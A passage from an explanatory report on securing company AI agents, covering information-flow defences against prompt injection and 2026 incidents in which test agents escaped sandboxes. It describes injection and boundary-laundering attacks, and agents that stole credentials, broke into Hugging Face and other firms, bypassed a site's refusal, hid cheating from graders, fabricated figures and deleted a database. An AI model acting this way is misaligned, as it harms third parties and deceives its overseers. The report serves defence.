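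Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its checks switched on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and judged that none was real. Without the checks, FIDES let through 21 attacks, about as many as the best filter (20).

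This table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of work | No protection | Checks without placeholders | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel booking | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
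| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Placeholders recovered some of the lost work in every category except travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the placeholders only made the work harder for GPT-4o. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Many of the banking failures were intended. These tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill, and the checks can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

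These results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know where future attacks will appear, so it would have to treat far more data as untrusted or accept some gaps.

CaMeL appears to lower agents' performance, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes their performance with and without it as comparable. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others, and found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. One cause is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen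 any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to document the format of every tool's output.

### When agents pass text to one another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly split work between several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this instruction safely as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

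This failure, which they call boundary laundering, can occur without a mistake in any one agent. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable if at least one tool returns untrusted data. A manufacturer that gave its purchasing assistant a separate email agent would have this problem even if it protected both agents.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and data, which is passed as placeholders with its labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no protection to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

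The last improvement is small, from a handful of successful attacks to none. The proof is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the benchmark, which wasn't designed to exploit the weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all the agents without rules about who may receive which data. Their results show that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but not whether a permitted step could send a secret to the wrong person.

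### Leaks through choices

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two copies of the company's files differ only in the secret prices. If the assistant takes the same steps with both, an outsider who sees the results can't tell which copy it used. But if the prices change which steps it takes, the outsider can learn something about the prices from those steps.

For example, the buyer might ask the assistant to open Supplier B's order page only if B is cheaper than A. The assistant sends no price, but B sees the visit in its website's log and learns that A charges more. Each such comparison reveals one yes-or-no answer. If B could arrange ten of them, changing its own price each time, it could identify A's price to the cent among 1,024 possibilities (2¹⁰), such as €0.01 to €10.24.

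Costa and colleagues chose to leave this gap open. Closing it would mean banning almost any action that outsiders can see once the assistant has read a secret, which would make a purchasing assistant useless. Web browsers and phone security systems accept the same compromise.

CaMeL has similar gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that sends one harmless request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number. Error messages and the time a task takes can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting how often such a program may repeat a step and combining many requests into one. They work for a security company, and they don't measure how much data an attacker could extract in practice. A few bits could be enough to reveal a price, but a recipe or a source code file would take far longer to leak this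 way.

### Wrong labels

The checks depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If an employee copies an outsider into an email about prices by mistake, the outsider becomes a permitted reader, and the program will let the assistant send the email to that person again. A label can also omit colleagues with whom people have shared a document, and the checks then block legitimate work.

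Labels can also become too strict without anyone making a mistake. After the assistant reads both suppliers' prices, neither supplier may read anything it writes, so it can't send Supplier A a thank-you note for a delivery. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and suggests measuring how much each input affected an output, for example by removing the input and seeing whether the output changes. If Supplier B's prices made no difference to the thank-you note, the program could leave their label off it. The paper presents this as an open problem.

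Some secrets also have to leave the company. For example, a buyer can't place an order without telling the supplier a price, so someone has to approve an exception. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a filter finds nothing suspicious, but they warn that relying on filters weakens the guarantee. An adaptive attacker would then only have to get past the filter.

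### Approval by habit

When the program would block an action, it can ask a person to approve it instead. Many products already ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. They argue that researchers should judge information-flow control partly by how many of these requests it makes unnecessary.

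They measured this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Asking only about actions that broke the label rules reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the rules and tries to find a plan that satisfies them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

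On a second benchmark, in which agents used simulated websites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and never asked for approval. Attackers diverted unprotected agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and neither task required them to read what outsiders had written.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document as trusted. If a supplier's email lists ten changes to an order, the buyer can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but makes a careless approval more dangerous. If the email contains a hidden instruction, endorsing the email makes that instruction trusted too, and the program will no longer prompt the user about actions that result from it.

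Whether this could expose the price file depends on how the company combines the two rules. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the model made the decision in a trusted context, reasoning that a user who asks for a disclosure probably intends it. Under that policy, a buyer who endorsed the email could let the price file out. If the company checked the recipients every time, the program would still block the disclosure, but it would also block the buyer when he had a good reason to share a price.

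## Agents that entered systems without permission

Information-flow control governs what a company's own agent does with data the company has labelled, so it can't protect the company from somebody else's agent. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered the systems of organisations that had no connection with their work. Many of these agents were being tested on their hacking skills, in environments that should have had no route to the outside world.

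### Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own secrets

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, the hacking test during which OpenAI's agents used their improvised message board. In July 2026, some of the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the software server they shared. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help with the test, and set out to get it.

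OpenAI reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They got in partly with login tokens that Hugging Face's users had left on public web pages. One agent found 14 of these in a single dataset. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the worker programs that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. In under 13 hours they went from one worker program to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

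The agents also took data belonging to Hugging Face's customers. One agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. The large file came from CyberGym, a second hacking test, so the agents were still looking for test answers. But to reach them, they went through source code and passwords, which most companies would count among their most valuable secrets. One agent altered a private code repository, though the change never reached a working product.

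Some of the victims were bystanders. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that the agents also accessed four other public services. According to OpenAI's report, the agents stored stolen credentials in a user's account at an unnamed storage service. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not breached.

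The agents also reached OpenAI's own secrets. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used it to regain administrator access. With that access, they obtained access tokens for the service OpenAI uses to manage its secrets. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the break-in, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July. Readers depend on OpenAI for that account, and on CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI brought in to check its main findings.

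### Hacking tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations.

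All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the internet connection open, although Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same organisation. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one, took credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

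In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, not mentioned in the task, that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent its credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

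In the last run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced its findings on 4 August. Scientific American reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code for a real software project and invented online identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions for AI coding software,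 a prompt injection attack carried out by the agent itself.

AISI found no evidence of harm. It called the sequence with the invented identities its clearest example of an agent showing sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically asked to. Scientific American attributes the sequence to Mythos 5, but the news agency AAP reported that AISI hadn't said which agent was responsible. A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

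AISI counted every out-of-scope action in one challenge, including failed attempts, and found them in 8.2% of runs. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations across a very large collection of tests, and found them in about one run in 23,500. Because the counts cover different behaviour and different tests, the gap between the rates is little evidence of a difference between the models.

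### Agents looking up figures

In a hacking test, the agent is told to attack something. OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which the agent had an ordinary research task, which looks much more like the work a company would give a purchasing assistant.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after finding a way around the site's refusal of its request. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning text as it worked. A second model graded the work but didn't consistently mark the behaviour as a problem, so the training signal was at best mixed.

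Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another case, in which the model's task was to look up public data. The model got into an organisation's internal system and made changes there, and it still had access after the changes had been undone. It downloaded 147,451 rows from tables that were not public and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. This is the largest count of non-public records in any of these cases.

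Two smaller cases show how an agent can treat an exposed credential as permission. A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its reasoning text, the model questioned whether it was allowed to do this, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that searched for exposed API keys and used them without authorisation to look for earnings figures. When this failed, the model made up the figures and presented them as data from the source the user had requested.

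Several of the cases involve government sites. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to the country's national health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI also confirmed unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. The hospital bed case also dates from June, and OpenAI did not tell Forlini which government's site was involved, so it may be the same incident as the Australian one.

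Sözcü mainly reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment copied 53 images to outside image-hosting sites. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, and OpenAI was using them for training. The sites didn't list the images, but anyone with the address could open them. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI had removed the information that linked the images to accounts, so it couldn't tell the users concerned. It did not make clear whether the images were private photographs or computer-generated pictures.

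### An escaped agent at WorkOS

AI developers are no longer the only people whose test agents have escaped. In October 2026, WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, found that someone had been taking customer records from an internal sales tool. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes this to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment.

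A researcher was running hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, a free program in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the agent obtained customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with parts of sales and support conversations. A competitor would value the conversations more than the phone numbers.

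The claim that the agent accessed WorkOS's data by accident rests on the researcher's word. The researcher came forward voluntarily, and an independent forensic firm matched the technical evidence to WorkOS's logs. The match confirms whose agent it was, but not what the researcher intended or whether the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* notes that nobody has published how the agent left its environment. WorkOS accepts part of the blame because the tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential left over from development.

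Such doubts are reasonable because criminals and spies also use ARTEX. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) lists several deliberate campaigns, including one by a group linked to China that targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. In one theft that Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

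In attacks like these, a person intended the break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an operator who ordered the attack, chose the targets, put three machines off limits, and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on". The attack was still highly autonomous, because the agent found its own way around security software.

Newspaper reports often blur this distinction. Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) covers a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. An agent described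 as "autonomous" may still have been sent by a person, so these cases belong with Hugging Face and WorkOS only if it turns out that nobody sent the agents.

### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Task | Boundary crossed | Data reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hacking test | Sandbox; Hugging Face's production systems | Four private code repositories, production credentials, customers' private data | Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
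| OpenAI agents inside OpenAI, July | Hacking test | Sandbox; research network | Access tokens for the secrets service | OpenAI's monitoring, 19 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Hacking test | A real company with the fictional target's name | Credentials; access to several hundred database rows | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Hacking test | Public software registry; a security company | The security company's credentials | Anthropic, by 24 July |
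| Unreleased Claude model, one run | Hacking test | A company's web application | Credentials | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| AISI, 10 of 122 runs | Hacking test | 19 actions outside the permitted scope | No harm found | AISI's monitoring; announced 4 August |
| OpenAI model, hospital beds, June | Research question | A government site's access controls | 24 years of data | OpenAI; published in October |
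| OpenAI model, public data search, June | Research question | An organisation's internal system | 147,451 non-public rows | OpenAI; published in October |
| Researcher's agent at WorkOS, October | Hacking test | Test environment; WorkOS's sales tool | Customer contacts and conversations | WorkOS, 30 October |

Hugging Face, WorkOS and OpenAI, whose monitoring raised the alarm about its own network, are the only owners in the table known to have noticed an intrusion themselves. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries five days later, after the agent had finished its bulk download. Anthropic reached two of its three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest of the incidents dated from April.

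Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but did not know who was responsible. Open Forum's *Running amok* recounts that the company first suspected a deliberate attack by another leading AI developer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored externally, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

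OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the shared server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

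The delay was partly due to how OpenAI classified the problem. The company later said that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, largely as a research question. Research findings can wait for publication, but a security team has a duty to warn victims. From 24 May, OpenAI's agents were also writing to an outside wiki, where a moderator spotted them in June and began deleting their pages, according to SiliconANGLE. The agents put up backup pages. Forlini reports that OpenAI published four June cases in October, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

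By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many of those organisations lost data.

### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. The difference matters to anyone with secrets to protect, because an operator can repair a badly sealed test environment, but a disposition in the model is present wherever the model is used.

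Anthropic has a good case about the start of each run. Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, designers of such exercises often include realistic details, and nothing in the prompt limited where Claude could look for the flag, so a real company's website looked like a well-made part of the exercise. Claude also got out through a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in any run.

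The false belief can excuse the initial entry, but it doesn't explain or excuse what followed. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model's reasoning text eventually identified the system as real, and the model continued anyway.

Anthropic replies that models which recognised a real system and continued did so because they thought it was part of the challenge. Its account of the incident gives that reasoning for only two of the four runs and omits what the model wrote to justify continuing in the other two. Anthropic has withheld those transcripts to protect the organisations involved. When it published its post, it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts, which could show whether the explanation also holds for the other two runs.

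Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, so it was not evidence of a simulation. The model also went to great lengths to open an account on the registry, and tried several times, without success, to find money for a phone number. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of how the model should behave, whether or not it believed the internet was real.

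The unreleased model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged because this was the newest of the three models, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. AISI's results are another reason for caution, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and took 17 of the 19 actions.

The operational reading is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents broke a boundary that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI could not have authorised the intrusion because the systems belonged to someone else. The models also sometimes tried to hide from the automated grader that they had obtained an answer by cheating, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. This concealment suggests that the models had at least some representation of what the grader would reject.

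*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* suggests telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely, then checking whether it misbehaves less. If it does, that would be evidence that the model can tell its developers don't want the behaviour, though it might also have taken the warning as a new instruction to stay within bounds.

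The research tasks are the best evidence for misalignment, even though they did less damage. Nobody had told the model in the hospital case to attack anything. The website had refused the model's request, and the model raised the ethical problem more than once in its reasoning text before it went on. The grader's inconsistent marks may help explain why training had not removed the behaviour, but a misunderstanding about a simulation does not explain why the model went around a refusal.

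### From hacking tests to office work

None of the rates from these tests apply to a purchasing assistant, because a capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to break into something and a request to compare bearing prices does not. The developers had also switched off the filters that normally stop their models from helping with attacks, to measure what the models could do, although Anthropic's models kept their safety training. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

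Both companies say their customer safeguards would have made a difference. Besides measuring the hundredfold reduction with its product's instructions and software, OpenAI ran a second model over records from the incident. This model checks an agent's riskier steps before they happen, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. The developers ran these tests themselves, after the fact, on behaviour they already knew was harmful.

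Safeguards against hacking may also miss intrusions that look like ordinary use. If the purchasing assistant opens a payroll file with a colleague's password, the login looks the same as the colleague's own. Zhang and Jiang's safety filter missed most harms of this kind.

The tests do apply to companies as targets of agents. Claude used only basic techniques against the three organisations, such as exploiting weak passwords, and WorkOS lost its records through a predictable credential. A manufacturer that has never bought an AI product could lose its price file to an agent whose owner had never heard of the company. The loss would be the same whatever the agent's task, and however good the developer's intentions.

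OpenAI's research cases are closer to office work, since a purchasing assistant also looks up figures and runs into websites that deny it access. But the agents in those cases were working for a developer, in training or tests. OpenAI cautions that its published reports describe individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs. The reports do show that a model can respond to a refusal by breaking in, even when it hasn't been given a hacking task.

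Jungco argues in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that AISI's findings show autonomy can cause security incidents when nobody matches an agent's goal, tools and permissions with continuous technical oversight. She does not take them to mean that business agents are inherently malicious. Her explanation fits the known cases from ordinary use better than the idea that the agents are hostile.

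Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running Claude 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of a company, apparently PocketOS, while dealing with a technical error. The incident is almost identical to Siu and colleagues' hypothetical of the deleted database. Afterwards the agent produced a statement that it had violated every principle it had been given. This statement is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to account for a disaster will produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes what caused the action.

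In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice about what appears to be the other case, the gym booking. The agency adds that the user had not explicitly approved removing the other customer from the waiting list, and that the agent could not undo this. It advises people to use such agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

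Neither case exposed a secret to an outsider. The coding agent destroyed data it could already reach, and the personal agent made another customer lose a place in a queue. Known intrusions by agents in ordinary use are few and mild compared with those from tests. Part of the difference is probably real, because office tasks rarely reward a break-in, but companies may also miss more of the intrusions that happen in ordinary use. Anthropic could count its six runs because it had searched the records of all 141,006, and few companies could do the same for their purchasing assistant.

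## Limiting what an agent can reach

In many of the intrusions that came to light in 2026, an agent used something left within its reach, such as a live internet connection, a key on a public web page or a weak password. A company that buys an AI model has little influence over how the model behaves, but it can decide which files, accounts and networks the model can use. These controls work the same way whether an agent misbehaves because of a planted instruction, a habit from training or a mistake.

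### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat a model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A phone app can request the contact list, but the operating system controls whether the app gets it. For agents, a reference monitor plays this role. It is a program between the model and everything the model could affect, and it checks each proposed action against a written policy and blocks any action the policy doesn't permit.

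A monitor that checks an agent's actions against a policy works only if every action passes through it, which engineers call complete mediation, and the model can't alter the monitor or the policy. If the policy doesn't let a purchasing assistant open the payroll file, the monitor blocks any attempt, and the company doesn't need to know why the assistant tried.

However, the monitor applies the policy as written, so if the policy lets the assistant read the price file and write to suppliers, the monitor will allow an email that quotes one supplier's price to another. The paper acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of checking whether a policy captures what people meant. It also argues against using a second language model as the monitor, because a model's judgement can vary and an attacker can write text that fools both models.

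*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the main official guidance, is less strict and recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May jointly with the US National Security Agency and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. The two positions are compatible if fixed rules take precedence over the second agent's judgement. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

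### Permissions for one task

Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its current task needs. Suppose the price file covers 500 parts from each of 40 suppliers, or 20,000 prices. Comparing three suppliers' prices for one bearing requires only three of those prices. If the assistant can read only those three, a leak by any route exposes three prices instead of 20,000.

Somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and the assistant will fail whenever they allow too little. The company may also have to reorganise its data, because a file server that grants access only to whole files can't limit the assistant to three rows of one.

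Least privilege often fails after an agent is deployed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits all of its access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The guidance recommends checking authorisation at every request, because a permission can outlast the reason for granting it. These checks do not protect a secret that the agent needs for its task.

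### An identity of its own

If the purchasing assistant runs under a buyer's login, the file server can't distinguish the two, so the assistant can open everything the buyer can, and the log attributes its actions to the buyer. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. It draws on public comments and conversations with the industry, and gives no figure.

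The alternative is to give the assistant its own account, linked to the person it works for. The assistant doesn't inherit the buyer's access to unrelated files, and the company can shut it off without locking out the buyer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of agents, refusing any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running.

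OpenAI's experience shows the risk of shared logins. The company had given many of its test agents the same credential for their shared software server, and in May the agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw. After agents took control of the server, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs.

Separate accounts take work to create, review and delete, though some of the tools already exist. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, which lets a person delegate limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. But an identity shows which agent acted, not who was steering it. In the procurement example, the log looked normal because the hijacked agent used its own trusted account. Outside the company, a supplier's website may be unable to distinguish an agent from a person with the same login.

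### Keys that expire and stay out of the model's view

Most digital keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

One remedy for stolen keys is to make them expire, ideally as soon as the job is done. If a thief steals a one-year key at a random moment, it has six months left on average, while a 15-minute key has seven and a half minutes. The thieves who tried Dragos's bait keys within hours would have been too late to use a 15-minute key, but the agent in the theft that Microsoft described needed only five minutes. NIST therefore also recommends tokens that work only together with a secret held by the rightful program, so that a thief can't use a copied token alone.

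The company can also keep credentials away from the model. For example, a separate program can hold the password to a supplier's ordering site and add it to each request the model writes. Since the model never sees the password, it can't copy it into an email or send it to an outside AI service, as the coding assistant in NordLayer's account did.

This takes extra engineering for every service the agent uses, and the program that holds the keys becomes a target, as OpenAI's secrets service did in July. Hiding the password also doesn't limit what the assistant does with its access. An assistant that is allowed to place orders can place a bad one without seeing the password.

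### Sandboxes and closed networks

A sandbox on a buyer's laptop would keep an agent away from saved passwords and unrelated documents. A separate control denies outbound network access by default, allowing only a short list of outside addresses. With both in place, an agent that gets hold of a secret has few places to send it.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that several of this summer's escapes depended on unintended openings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to search GitHub for answers to a test. Anthropic's six runs also began with a connection that should have been closed. An enforced default of no outbound access would have kept Claude away from all three organisations, whether or not it treated the environment as a simulation.

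This control would greatly hinder the purchasing assistant, which couldn't look at a new supplier's website until somebody added the site to the list. The company could run the search for new suppliers as a separate task, with open web access and no access to confidential files.

A list of approved destinations also protects less than it appears to if one of them can reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the shared software server did, and it made requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as a failure of complete mediation, because the restrictions covered the agents' own connections but not the server's. A company drawing up such a list has to check what each approved service can reach.

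### Containment after July

The OpenAI report of August 2026 describes a new design for the company's research systems, which assumes that an attacker or an agent will sometimes take over a machine or a service. OpenAI said it was making these changes:

- Research systems may connect only to a tightly controlled set of outside destinations.
- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. Where a workflow needs web content, they can use only a service that supplies cached pages.
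- High-risk code must run in sandboxes built on virtual machines, which separate it from the computer underneath.
- Two independent layers of network controls surround those sandboxes, and jobs can't change their own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that jobs can still reach.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly test whether the barriers hold.

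The independence of the layers matters most. If each of two layers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000. If both depend on the same server, one flaw in it can defeat them both. OpenAI earlier repaired a single component, the shared server, and this kept agents off the internet for only a few days.

This is OpenAI's own description, and much of it is about work in progress. Anthropic's incidents needed a simpler fix, since a test from inside the sandbox before each run would have revealed the open connection.

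### Approval for actions nobody can undo

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or sending outbound network traffic. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The university lab's agent treated the word "continué" as permission to install software, which shows that an approval should name the specific action.

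A disclosure can't be undone either, so the purchasing assistant's emails to outsiders belong on the list. The buyer has to see the message itself and its recipients, because an agent's summary may be wrong, as it was in the refund test run by the Singapore and Korean institutes.

If the assistant writes 60 external emails a day and the buyer spends 30 seconds reviewing each before approving it, the reviews take half an hour, and he may soon approve emails without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person accepts one. It mentions approving a whole plan in advance as one way to reduce the prompts. It also warns that agents may use requests for human input to ask for passwords, which would let them act as the employee and undo the benefit of a separate identity.

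### The purchasing assistant, before and after

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The buyer's login | Its own account, linked to the buyer who gave it the task |
| Price file | Every price, and the most the company would pay | Current prices for the part in question; never the maximum |
| Email | The buyer's whole mailbox | The conversations the task concerns |
| Passwords | In a file the assistant can read | Held by a separate program; access ends with the task |
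| Internet | Any address | Approved suppliers' sites |
| Files and programs | Everything on the buyer's laptop | A sandbox with the task's files |
| Orders and external email | Sent without review | Sent after the buyer approves the exact text |

The new permissions would stop the assistant from using a colleague's password from an old email, since it could no longer search the mailbox. They would not reliably stop it from telling Supplier B what Supplier A charges, because it still has both prices and can write to B. Unless the company also labels its data and tracks where it goes, the buyer's approval is the only safeguard against this.

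The company could instead split the job in two. One session compares the suppliers' prices and can write only to the buyer. A second session negotiates with Supplier B and can read only B's own quotes and emails, so it has no information that B doesn't already have. The buyer then has to pass the results of the comparison to the second session himself, and he decides what to include.

Even this arrangement gives an agent more access than official advice recommends. The Australian Signals Directorate would keep agents away from anything as sensitive as the price file, and its guidance suggests first considering whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping the task altogether.

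### The case for broad access

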